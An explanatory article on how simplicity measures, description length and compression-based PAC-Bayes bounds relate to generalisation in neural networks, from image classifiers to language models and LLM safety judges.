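# Simplicity, generalisation and robustness in neural networks

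## What "simple" and "generalise" mean for a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, which engineers tune on examples. The network generalises if it also gives good answers on inputs outside those examples. Many networks have more constants than examples, so in principle they could memorise each example and learn nothing else, but they often generalise well. A popular explanation is that training finds a simple setting of the constants among the many that fit the examples, and that simple settings generalise. This is a version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. It is probably partly right, but researchers use "simple" for several different properties of a network and "generalise" for several kinds of success, so a claim that is true for one combination of meanings can be false for another.

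### Networks, weights, loss and training

For example, a network might classify photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour images in ten classes (airplanes, cats, trucks and so on). Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers. The numbers pass through layers of units. Each unit multiplies each incoming number by a constant, adds up the results plus one more constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This output rule, called the ReLU, is common, but others exist. The last layer converts its numbers into ten probabilities, one per class. The constants are called the network's weights, or parameters. Its architecture is the layout of its layers, which the engineer chooses beforehand.

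Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a score called the loss. For an input x with correct label y, the usual loss is −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The loss is zero when this probability is 1 and grows without limit as it approaches zero. The training program starts from random weights, takes a small batch of examples, computes how the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and a run repeats the step hundreds of thousands of times. Engineers often add a regulariser to reduce overfitting. Weight decay, for example, shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. A network is said to interpolate its data if it gets every training example right by the end of training.

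### Kinds of success

In-distribution generalisation is performance on new examples from the same source as the training data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, a philosophical study of the debate, set out the standard formalism. Training examples and new examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution D. The true risk of a classifier h is the probability that it gets a fresh draw wrong,

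L_D(h) = P[h(X) ≠ Y],

and its empirical error is the fraction of the training sample that it gets wrong. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap. A small gap is not yet success: a network that is wrong on 40% of its training data and on 40% of new data has no gap at all.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is performance on examples from a different source than the training data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses a well-known case in which a network must sort photographs of birds into water birds and land birds, and the water birds mostly appear in front of water. If the background matches the bird in 95% of the photographs, a network that uses only the background scores 95% on new photographs from the same source, but 5% on a collection where the backgrounds match only 5% of the time. The background is a shortcut,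 and the in-distribution score doesn't show that the network relies on it.

Adversarial robustness means still giving the right answer when someone makes small changes to the input to cause an error. Random noise is a poor test of it. For example, a classifier might compute its score by adding up the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, some with a plus sign and some with a minus. Random changes of 0.01 per value mostly cancel, and typically shift the score by about 0.55. An attacker who knows the signs can choose the direction of every change and shift the score by 30.7. Such a classifier may do well on ordinary new images, even noisy ones, and still fail on an altered image that looks unchanged to a person.

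### Things that can be simple

The class of models is the set of all functions that an architecture can produce by varying its weights. Its capacity is how flexibly it can fit arbitrary data. One standard measure, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible yes/no pattern. A class with few parameters can still have high capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the classic example of the family sin(ax), which has a single parameter, a, but infinite VC dimension.

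A single parameter, a, can memorise any "yes" or "no" labelling of the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, if the answer is "yes" where sin(ax) is positive and "no" where it is negative. For example, a = 1,011π gives the labels no, yes, no. At x = 0.1 the angle is 101.1π, which leaves 1.1π after whole turns, so the sine is negative. At 0.01 it is 10.11π, which leaves 0.11π, so the sine is positive. At 0.001 it is 1.011π, and the sine is negative again. For a longer list, a/π still ends in a 1, and the digits before it, read from right to left, are 1 for each "no" and 0 for each "yes". The parameter therefore needs a digit for every label.

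Conversely, a class can have tiny capacity even if none of its functions is simple in any ordinary sense. An example is a class of just two functions, each a table of a million random answers. In classical learning theory, good generalisation depends on the capacity of the class, not on whether its members are simple.

The function is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the network computes, and it can be much simpler or more complex than the weights. If a network has a million random weights and those in its last layer are set to zero, it gives the same output for every picture. That function is very simple, but no method can losslessly compress the remaining weights. Conversely, two ReLU units can compute 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Ten identical pairs of these units, each taking the previous pair's output as its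 input, produce a sawtooth graph with 1,024 straight segments. This function is extremely jagged, even though a few repeated weights describe it completely.

A network's weights can be simple in several ways. They can be few, small, or describable in few bits. Having few weights doesn't guarantee a short description, since a single weight in the sine family may take a great many bits. A weight matrix can also be low-rank, which means that its rows are all combinations of a few basic rows. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank 10 can be described with about 20,000 numbers instead of a million, though none of its entries has to be zero or small.

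Finally, there is the mechanism, the sequence of steps the network uses to compute its output. For example, a network can determine whether a string of ten binary digits contains an odd number of ones by keeping a running tally that switches between even and odd at each 1, or by looking up the string in a table of all 1,024 strings and their answers. Both methods compute the same function, so testing inputs and outputs cannot reveal which one the network uses.

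### The measures

Parameter count, the number of weights, is the easiest measure of simplicity to calculate, but it can be very misleading, as the sine family shows.

The weight norm measures the overall size of the weights, usually by the sum of their squares. A model with more parameters can have a smaller norm. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, fitted two curves to the same ten data points, one using 40 random ReLU units and the other 4,000. The norm of the coefficients, rescaled for the number of units, was about 695 for the small model and 159 for the large one, whose curve looked smoother. But the norm is an imperfect measure of simplicity, because doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it generally changes the norm without changing the function. Small weights can also hold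 a lot of information. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, give the capacity of a single positive weight as log(λ/δ), where λ is its maximum size and δ its precision. Weight decay limits λ but not δ, so the network can still store detail in the fine digits.

Sharpness is how quickly the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. Low sharpness is called flatness. The same doubling and halving also changes sharpness.

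The learning coefficient, from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, measures how fast the volume of good weight settings shrinks as the standard for "good" tightens. Suppose the loss of a two-weight model exceeds its minimum by w₁² + w₂². The settings within a tolerance ε fill a disc of area πε, so a tolerance 100 times tighter leaves a hundredth of the area. If the excess is only w₁², so that w₂ makes no difference, the good settings fill a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and the same tightening leaves a tenth of the area. The learning coefficients are the exponents of ε, 1 and ½, and the model with the lower coefficient counts as simpler. Multiplying the first loss by 100 makes its minimum much sharper but leaves the exponent at 1. In general, the volume scales as ε^λ, up to a logarithmic factor, where λ is the learning coefficient. *Compressibility Measures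 Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) converts this volume into a number of bits. A model that occupies more of the weight space takes fewer bits to write down, because its weights can be specified less precisely.

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify a model or data under a stated code. Kolmogorov complexity tries to remove the dependence on a particular code by taking the length of the shortest program that produces the object. A string of N ones has a complexity of roughly log N, because the program "print 1, N times" produces it, while a random string of N bits has a complexity of roughly N. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but any compression gives an upper bound because, as DeMoss and colleagues explain, a compressed file plus its decompressor is a program that prints the original.

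Complexity is still somewhat arbitrary because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes the complexity by at most the length of a program that translates between them. That difference is negligible for a very long string but may determine whether a rule of a few hundred bits counts as simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that which individual models are simple depends on the encoding. That seems right for short rules, and it is a good reason to ask which encoding was used whenever someone reports a description length.

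### Two ways to send a set of labels

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the same 1,000 inputs, but only the sender has the yes/no labels. If they share a model that gives probability p to the correct label, the sender can transmit that label in −log₂ p bits. Blier and Ollivier (2018) point out in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that this is the usual training loss in base 2. The training loss is therefore the length of a message that conveys the labels, excluding the bits needed to describe the model.

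A two-part code charges for the model openly. The sender and the receiver first agree on a class of models and on a code for its members. The sender picks a model θ, transmits it for L(θ) bits, and then uses it to transmit the labels. The whole message costs

L(θ) + Σ −log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)

bits, and the minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the θ that makes this total smallest.

Suppose the 1,000 labels look like coin flips, so that sending them directly takes 1,000 bits. A model that memorises them saves nothing, because it only moves the list from the second part of the message to the first. Now suppose someone finds a rule that takes 100 bits to write down and gets 5% of the labels wrong. The sender transmits the rule and gives each of its predictions a probability of 0.95. The 950 correct predictions take 0.074 bits each and the 50 wrong ones take 4.32 bits each, 286 bits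 in total, so the whole message takes about 386 bits. With only 100 labels, the message would take 129 bits with the rule and 100 without it, so MDL would favour memorising. The rule shortens the message only when there are more than about 140 labels.

Real coin flips would almost never allow such a saving. Blier and Ollivier prove this by counting short programs. For random labels, the chance that any program saves more than δ + 1 bits is at most 2^−δ, so the chance of saving 614 bits by luck is below 2^−600.

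For real deep networks, the two-part code takes far more bits than sending the labels directly. Sending the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 without a model takes 166,000 bits. Blier and Ollivier calculate that the weights of a good classifier, at 32 bits each, take more than 428 million bits, and that a published network compression method still left more than 14 million.

The prequential code transmits the labels without sending the network's weights. The sender and the receiver agree in advance on the architecture, the training procedure and the random seed. The sender transmits a first block of labels uncompressed, and both sides train the same network on that block and get identical weights. The sender uses this network to encode the next block, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until the receiver has all the labels and can train the final network as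 well.

Suppose the first 100 of the 1,000 labels take one bit each to encode. The network then errs on 20% of the next 300, at 0.72 bits per label, and on 5% of the last 600, at 0.286 bits per label. The total is 100 + 217 + 172, about 489 bits. Encoding all the labels with the finished network, at a 5% error rate throughout, would take 286 bits. The difference of roughly 200 bits is the regret, which is used as a proxy for the length of the network's description. A network that reached 5% errors straight after the first 100 labels would have a regret of only 71 bits. Marty and colleagues describe the regret as the area under the learning curve above its final level, so a simple model, by this measure, is one that takes few examples to learn.

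The prequential code gives very different results. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Blier and Ollivier used it to send the 60,000 training labels in 4,100 bits, against 199,000 without a model. On CIFAR-10 they needed 45,300 bits instead of 166,000, with a network that reached 93% test accuracy. Large networks can compress poorly at first. The CIFAR-10 network had trained on 5,000 examples before its running total of bits fell below the total for sending the labels without a model.

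Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, found correlations above 0.9 between the regret and generalisation error on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They also use the regret in a theorem of the kind that turns a short description into a guarantee. It is unclear how much such correlations explain. Each block serves as test data for the network trained on the blocks before it, so a short prequential code is largely a record of good generalisation at smaller sample sizes. The code's length also leaves out the architecture and training procedure, which are treated as shared knowledge, and much of what makes a network suited to images may come from them.

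### The random-label experiment

The modern debate about simplicity began with *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), which trained standard image classifiers twice, once on the real labels and once on random labels. One was a small version of Inception, a convolutional network (a type that scans an image with the same small filters everywhere), with 1,649,402 weights. Without explicit regularisers, it fitted the real CIFAR-10 training labels perfectly and scored 85.75% on the test images. On random labels it also reached 100% on the training set, but scored 9.78% on the test set, where guessing gives 10%. Both runs used the same training settings, and training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted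 95.2% of the random labels.

In the experiment, the same architecture and optimiser reached functions that fit pure noise. This rules out the simple form of what was then a natural explanation of good generalisation, that the architecture, or the part of it that training can reach, forms a suitably restricted class. It also means that bounds that depend only on the capacity of that class give no useful guarantee. Adding regularisers did not make the explanation work. Weight decay and random cropping of the images raised Inception's test accuracy to 89.05%, a useful gain but small compared with the 76-point gap between real and random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. For CIFAR-10 that is 103,072 weights, far fewer than any of their networks had.

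Parameter count doesn't explain the differences between architectures either. A fully connected network with 1,735,178 weights, slightly more than Inception, also fitted the real labels perfectly but scored only 52.39% on the test set.

Description length does distinguish the two runs. By the counting argument above, a network that reproduces 50,000 random ten-way labels must carry very nearly 166,000 bits about them, however its weights are encoded. Real labels allow a much shorter description, as the 45,300-bit message shows. Both of Zhang's runs use the same architecture and number of weights, so any simplicity is a property of the particular solution that training found. This doesn't explain why training finds the shorter solution when one exists.

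### Double descent

Textbooks used to draw test error against model size as a U-shaped curve, because small models miss real patterns and large ones fit noise. Belkin and colleagues extended the curve to larger models and found that error can fall a second time, a pattern they named double descent. In one experiment, they trained a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer on 10,000 MNIST digits and varied the number of first-layer features, N. Test error fell, then rose to a sharp peak at N = 10,000, where the model had just enough features to fit the training data exactly but had no predictive ability. Beyond the peak, error fell again, to below the lowest point of the U.

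Their explanation is based on the weight norm. When many settings of the weights fit the data, their procedure picks the one with the smallest norm, and a larger model has more settings to pick from. The measured norm peaked at the threshold and then fell, as did the test error.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same shape in deep convolutional networks and in transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Instead of counting parameters, they measured effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. The peak in test error occurs where this number roughly equals the number of training examples. Longer training raises effective complexity, so a single large network could get better, then worse, then better again. Extra data moves the peak towards larger models, and in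 one translation task some models did worse with 4.5 times as many examples. Wrong labels in the training data made the effect much stronger. Without them, the peak on CIFAR-10 flattened into a plateau, though a peak remained on CIFAR-100.

Later papers present double descent as less remarkable than it first seemed. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to about three decades before it was named and reproduces it in a linear model, so it is not unique to deep networks. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), practices such as early stopping remove it, which may be why studies of how language models improve with size generally do not show it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better.

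Much of the peak seems to come from relying on a single fitted network at the size where the fit is most fragile. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports that the loss is most sensitive to small changes in the input at the threshold, and that this sensitivity drops quickly as networks grow past it. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) compared single networks with an average over many networks sampled by a noisy form of training. On CIFAR-10 with wholly random labels, a single network near the threshold had a test loss of 8.66, while the average had 2.30, the same as a uniform guess over ten classes. The average showed no pronounced peak. The noisy training differs from SGD in other ways too, but averaging ordinary SGD networks also helped. With 20% random labels, averaging 32 or more networks removed the rise in test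 loss between the two network sizes compared, although averaging 16 did not remove it with wholly random labels. Cheng and Spiegel still regard the general cause of the peak as poorly understood.

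## Theorems that turn a short description into a guarantee

The random-label experiment ruled out useful guarantees that depend only on what an architecture can fit. Other guarantees depend on the particular network that training produces. If that network has a short description, its error on new in-distribution data is unlikely to be much higher than its error on the training data, no matter how many other networks the architecture allows. The proof needs only two standard inequalities.

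### The description-length bound

Suppose someone chooses a classifier before seeing any data and then tests it on n examples. Its error on these examples should be close to its true error, just as the share of heads in many coin flips should be close to the coin's bias. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the true error exceeds the measured error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²).

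This doesn't apply directly to a trained network, because training picks the network by looking at the examples. A classifier that guesses yes or no at random has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of getting at most 30 out of 100 examples wrong. But if someone tries a million such classifiers, about 40 will do that well, and they will all still be wrong half the time on new data. A guarantee for the chosen classifier therefore has to hold for all the candidates at once.

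The chance that at least one candidate exceeds its limit is at most the sum of the candidates' separate chances of doing so. To keep this sum small, we allow candidates with longer descriptions a smaller chance of exceeding their limits.

Each description is a codeword from a binary code that must be fixed before seeing the data. No codeword may be the beginning of another, so that a receiver can tell where a description ends. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this condition. A long sequence of fair coin flips, written as 0s and 1s, begins with a given L-bit codeword with probability 2^−L. It can't begin with two different codewords, so these probabilities add up to at most 1, which is Kraft's inequality. For the four codewords above, the sum is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.

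Now let δ be the acceptable probability of any failure at all, and give each candidate an allowance of δ·2^−L. By Kraft's inequality, the allowances add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to the allowance and solving for t gives the bound. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the code satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For example, with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and a failure probability of 0.05, a network that can be described in 8,000 bits (one kilobyte) has a gap of at most 0.24. At 80,000 bits the limit is 0.74, so even a network with no training errors is only guaranteed to classify 26% of new images correctly. Above about 117,000 bits, the guarantee is no better than guessing among the ten classes. The small Inception network from the random-label experiment takes 53 million bits at 32 bits per weight, and the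 formula limits its error to about 1,900%, a bound that researchers call vacuous.

The limit is tighter for a network with no training errors. A classifier with true error ε gets all n examples right with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The same argument then gives a limit of (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n. For the 8,000-bit network, this is 0.11 instead of 0.24. Sharper versions of the theorem cover networks with a low but nonzero training error.

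The theorem is consistent with the random-label experiment. A network that has memorised 50,000 random ten-way labels takes nearly 166,000 bits to describe. For that length, the first formula gives a bound of 1.07 on the gap between training and test error, which guarantees nothing because the gap can't exceed 1.

The code must be fixed before anyone sees the data. Otherwise, someone could train a network, assign it the codeword 0, and claim a one-bit description. Anything else fixed in advance doesn't count toward the description's length. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, call this material a helper string. It can include the random initial weights, so the code only has to describe how training changed them.

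### Limits of the guarantee

The bound assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data. Suppose a 1,000-bit rule sorts birds by their background and gets 5% of 50,000 training photographs wrong, while a 10,000-bit rule looks at the bird itself and gets none wrong. The basic formula limits the true error of the background rule to 13% and that of the bird rule to 26%. The background rule gets the better guarantee, although it fails when the backgrounds change. The bound also doesn't cover adversarial robustness, because it limits only the average error on ordinary examples from the source.

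The bound limits the error only from above, so a network with a long description can still generalise well. For example, a simple classifier can store every training image and give a new image the label of the most similar one. On MNIST it gets roughly 97% of new digits right, but the stored digits take tens of millions of bits even after compression, so the bound is vacuous. The bound does imply that overfitting requires a long description. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) proves that if a training procedure tends to overfit, there is a limit on how far anyone can compress the networks it produces.

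For most practical purposes, a test set is a much better way to measure in-distribution error. With 10,000 labelled images not used in training, Hoeffding's inequality limits the true error to 1.2 percentage points above the measured error, at the same 95% confidence, whatever the size of the network. The description-length bound is interesting mainly because it connects generalisation to simplicity, though it can be valid without explaining why a network generalises.

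### PAC-Bayes bounds

The basic bound charges for every bit of every weight, even if many of these bits make no difference to the output. A family of theorems called PAC-Bayes (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") gives some of them back. Instead of a code, it starts from a prior P, a probability distribution over networks that someone fixes before seeing the data. Instead of one trained network, it considers a distribution Q over networks, usually spread around the trained one. The cost L ln 2 in the bound becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

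KL(Q‖P) = the average, over networks drawn from Q, of ln(Q/P),

and the ln(1/δ) term grows slightly.

For example, suppose a weight can take 1,024 equally likely values under P, so that it takes ten bits to specify. If the network works equally well with any of 64 neighbouring values, Q can be spread evenly over those 64. The weight then contributes ln(1,024/64) nats, or four bits, to the divergence in the bound, instead of ten bits. A flat minimum therefore gets a better bound than a sharp one if the prior is the same.

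A code is a special case of a prior. Zhou and colleagues point out that any compression scheme implicitly reflects an assumption about which networks are plausible, because it compresses well only if the likely networks have short codewords. If P gives each network a probability proportional to 2^−L and Q puts all its probability on the trained network, PAC-Bayes reduces to the description-length bound, apart from small terms. If Q is spread over many networks, the guarantee covers the average error of networks drawn from Q, not the error of the trained network.

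### Informative bounds for image classifiers

Arora and colleagues looked for a property that would make trained networks compressible. They took VGG-19, a deep convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and added random noise to one layer's input, at 10% of the input's size. The noise faded quickly in later layers. A cruder version of a layer, with fewer independent parameters, can therefore replace the original, because later layers will mostly absorb the error. The resulting bounds were orders of magnitude better than earlier ones, but still vacuous according to Zhou and colleagues. They also covered only the compressed network, until *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extended them to the original.

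In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy proved the first informative bound for a deep network, an error of at most 16.1% on a two-class version of MNIST. They had to retrain the network to minimise the bound. Zhou and colleagues instead compressed the network with ordinary methods, pruning and quantisation, and then applied the theorem to the compressed network. They bounded the error at 46% on the full ten-class MNIST and 96.5% on ImageNet. Guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives an error of 99.9%, so their bound was the first proof that a realistic ImageNet network had learned anything general.

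Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, found much shorter descriptions by training the networks to be compressible. They fixed a modest number of random directions in the space of weights and trained only how far to move along each, then rounded these distances to a few learned values and compressed the result. Their best MNIST network took up 0.38 kilobytes, compared with 6.23 for Zhou and colleagues. The upper limits on the error fell to 11.6% for MNIST, 58.2% for CIFAR-10 and 93.5% for ImageNet.

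These bounds depend on structure in the data. Lotfi and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one, each with 500,000 weights. On normal CIFAR-10 images, the convolutional network compressed better and had the better bound. When they shuffled the pixels, which destroys the local patterns that convolutional filters pick up, it lost this advantage. When they shuffled the labels, the bound was 100% for both networks at every level of compression.

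Lotfi and colleagues reduced the CIFAR-10 error bound from 58.2% to 16.6% by training on one part of the data first and coding only the changes that the rest of the data made. But they argued that this bound tells us little about the learning process, because almost all the learning happens in the first stage, which the description leaves out. The result is close to an ordinary test on held-out data. Their other bounds give better guarantees for networks with fewer weights, although larger networks usually generalise better. They suspected that better compression methods might reverse this.

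### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent examples, and the tokens in a document are not independent, so the first bounds counted whole documents or long chunks of text as examples. This leaves far fewer examples than weights. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) reports an upper limit of 96.17% on how often a version of GPT-2, an early language model, fails to rank the correct token first, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. Reaching this limit required compressing the model so severely that it could no longer write sentences. A sample of its output begins "th he the startedt at its, the a more be power".

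*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) instead counts each token as an example. The bound holds even though tokens depend on one another, because it covers only the model's average loss if each next token in the training text were redrawn with the text before it unchanged. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly cover new documents. With so many more examples, much milder compression is enough, and the certified model writes coherent text.

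Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, sharpened the token-level bound. They studied models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, which is roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. Their bound depends mainly on C, the description length per training token, measured in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). For a vocabulary of V tokens, the loss on new tokens exceeds the training loss by at most

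C ln V + √(2C) + Σ√C + the loss that compression adds,

where Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The first term is proportional to C and not to its square root, which makes a big difference when C is small.

In their worked example, the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and uses three bits per weight. This makes C about 1/9, and the four terms add up to about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is around 2 nats, so the guaranteed loss is about 3.8, compared with 11 for a uniform guess over the vocabulary. They also applied the bound to the Pythia models, a family of open language models, at four bits per weight. The bound improved as the models grew, but mostly because the training loss fell. If the bits per weight and tokens per weight are fixed, C stays the same as the models grow, so the largest term in the gap doesn't shrink.

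### Requential coding

Quantisation uses a certain number of bits per weight, however little the network has learned. A billion-weight network trained on three sentences can be described briefly by its architecture, its random seed and those sentences, but no method that uses only the final weights is likely to find this description. The prequential code avoids this problem because the receiver can train the final network too, but the message must then encode every word of the training text, including unpredictable details of wording that hardly affect the resulting network.

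Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, start from the observation that the exact training text doesn't matter much. Another sample from the same source would have produced an equally good network. Their method therefore transmits a network, the student, that trains on text it has generated itself. A second network, the teacher, has usually trained on real data and selects what the student should learn from. The procedure is as follows:

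1. The sender and the receiver start with the same untrained student, the same training procedure and the same seed for generating random numbers.
2. The student generates a numbered list of candidate training batches. Both sides can produce the same list because they have the same student and the same seed.
3. The sender uses the teacher to choose one candidate, by a rule that gives the chosen batch the same probabilities as if the teacher had written it.
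4. The sender transmits only the number of the chosen candidate.
5. Both sides train the student on that batch and go back to step 2.

At the end the receiver has the trained student without ever having had the teacher or the real data.

A simple case shows why this takes few bits. Suppose that a batch is a single coin flip, and that heads has a probability of ½ under the student and ¾ under the teacher. The sender goes down the student's list of flips, accepts any heads, accepts any tails with a probability of ⅓, and stops at the first flip accepted. That flip is heads three-quarters of the time, matching the teacher, and the sender looks at 1.5 candidates on average. Over a large batch, more efficient selection rules bring the message length close to the KL divergence between teacher and student, which is 0.19 bits per flip, compared with one bit to encode a particular flip using the student's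 probabilities. If the student and the teacher agree completely, the sender always accepts the first candidate, and the message is almost empty.

For a whole batch, the expected message length is at most KL + 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits, where KL is the divergence in bits. Qiu and colleagues use batches of more than 100,000 tokens, so the last two terms add little, and the student's description length is approximately the sum of the divergences over training.

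Nobody could send a large model this way, because the number of candidates to search grows exponentially with the divergence. Qiu and colleagues instead calculate the length by drawing each batch directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences, which takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training. The calculated length is enough for a bound, which only requires that a code of that length exists. They also prove that the actual length would rarely be far from the calculated one, and estimate a difference of less than 1% for a model with 100 million weights.

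They tested the method on models with 100 million weights, each trained on two billion tokens of web text or of images turned into sequences of pixels. Per token, the requential code was 10 to 100 times shorter than the prequential code, which took more bits than the raw 32-bit weights. The requential code also took fewer than four bits per weight, and far fewer on two of the three datasets. For language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, it took about one bit per weight.

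The regret of the prequential code was also much larger than the length of the requential code. Qiu and colleagues treat the regret as a rough estimate because it isn't the length of a message that anyone could decode. However, Yang and colleagues prove that its expected value is an upper bound on a network's description length when the network fits its training data almost perfectly.

Qiu and colleagues trained models with 1.7 million to 247 million weights on two of the datasets, and with up to a billion on the third, and found that larger models needed fewer bits to reach the same loss. They also averaged the predictions of one, two, four or eight networks with 77 million weights each, and larger groups again had shorter descriptions at equal loss. This is strong evidence against treating parameter count as a measure of complexity, and it suggests that earlier bounds favoured small networks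 because the compression methods were too weak.

However, the comparison isn't entirely even, because decoding a larger student takes more computation. Qiu and colleagues think smaller models might also compress further if they were given as much.

A shorter code makes the language-model bound much tighter. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and 20 training tokens per weight, C ln V + √(2C) is about 2.0 nats at four bits per weight and 0.64 at one bit. For web-text models of up to a billion weights, Qiu and colleagues' bound was better than the one from four-bit quantisation, even though they assumed that quantisation did no damage. On text split into single characters, the certified gap for a model with 247 million weights was only 0.26 nats, compared with a loss of 4.6 nats for a uniform guess over the 96 characters.

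Bits per weight also fell steadily as the models grew. If that continues, C and the certified gap will approach zero. Finzi and colleagues had predicted this from the regret, but without a valid code to support the prediction.

The bound can also get worse during training. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but the description grew so quickly that the best guarantee came after about one pass through the data. The code can only grow, even if the student forgets what it learned, so the student may have a shorter description than the code gives. The guarantee applies only to the student, not to the teacher, which is the model trained on real data.

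### Certificates for language-model judges

Companies use language models to judge whether another model's output is safe. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify five such judges with up to eight billion weights. They keep the judge frozen and train a small set of adjustments to its weights, called an adapter, for each new safety benchmark. Only the adapter counts towards the description, as long as the frozen model is independent of the benchmark's examples.

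Their smallest adapter for an eight-billion-weight judge has one trained number in each of 32 layers, stored in two bits each, for a total of 64 bits. Standard quantisation also stores a 16-bit scale for every layer, which raises the total to 576 bits. Sharing one scale across all layers reduces it to 80. On their smallest benchmark, which has 792 examples, the basic formula gives a gap of 50 percentage points for 576 bits and 19 for 80 bits.

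On the largest benchmark, BeaverTails, with about 300,000 examples, the short adapters have certified error rates of at most 16.9% to 22.6%, depending on the judge. Ordinary LoRA adapters took 0.8 to 28 million bits and had no guarantee, but their test error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower. With so many examples, even a 500-bit adapter adds less than three percentage points by the basic formula, and most of the certified error is the judge's error on the training sample. The size of the frozen judge mattered less than the length of the adapter. The guarantees no longer hold if the model under supervision, its instructions or the mix of user prompts changes.

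### Certifying the original network through a surrogate

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, certify an ordinary network without compressing it. They train a second, simpler network, the surrogate, which has a good bound of its own. Whenever the original network is wrong about an input, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two networks disagree. Therefore

true error of the original ≤ true error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement.

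Measuring disagreement doesn't require labels, so a separate set of unlabelled examples is enough.

Bounds computed with compressed surrogates limit the error of an MNIST network to 3.45% and that of a CIFAR-10 network to 35.06%, with 99% confidence. The actual test errors were 0.50% and 5.84%. A bound based on weight norms, one of the few alternatives that apply to an unmodified network, gave a CIFAR-10 limit of about 4 × 10²¹ percent. For a GPT-2 classifier tested on product reviews, the surrogate method limited the loss to 0.152, compared with a measured loss of 0.010 and a maximum possible loss of 0.18.

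Simplicity contributes less to these results than it seems to. The CIFAR-10 surrogate was first trained on half of the training set, and the 0.03-kilobyte description covers only what it learned afterwards, which was little or nothing. The best limits, 1.79% for MNIST and 17.36% for CIFAR-10, don't depend on description length. They came from surrogates that were trained on a random part of the data and then tested on the rest.

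### Research agents and short messages

The same theorem can also limit overfitting to a validation set, a set of examples kept out of training. Researchers often compare many models on one validation set and use the scores to decide what to try next. After enough rounds, the best model may score well only because it happens to suit those particular examples. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied this with AI agents that design and train models. One agent, the explorer, improved its models using validation scores. Another summarised the winning strategy in a short message, and a third, the reproducer, had to rebuild the model from only that message and the training data.

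Only the message carries information about the validation set, so L is the length of the message, however many weights the final model has. Across eight tasks, from census data to language modelling, 32-token messages were enough for the reproducer to match the explorer's score to within 5% at 38 of 41 points where the explorer had improved. The guarantee covers the reproducer's model but not the explorer's, and it is still loose if every sequence of tokens is treated as equally likely. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and 5,000 validation examples, a 32-token message allows a gap of 19 percentage points.

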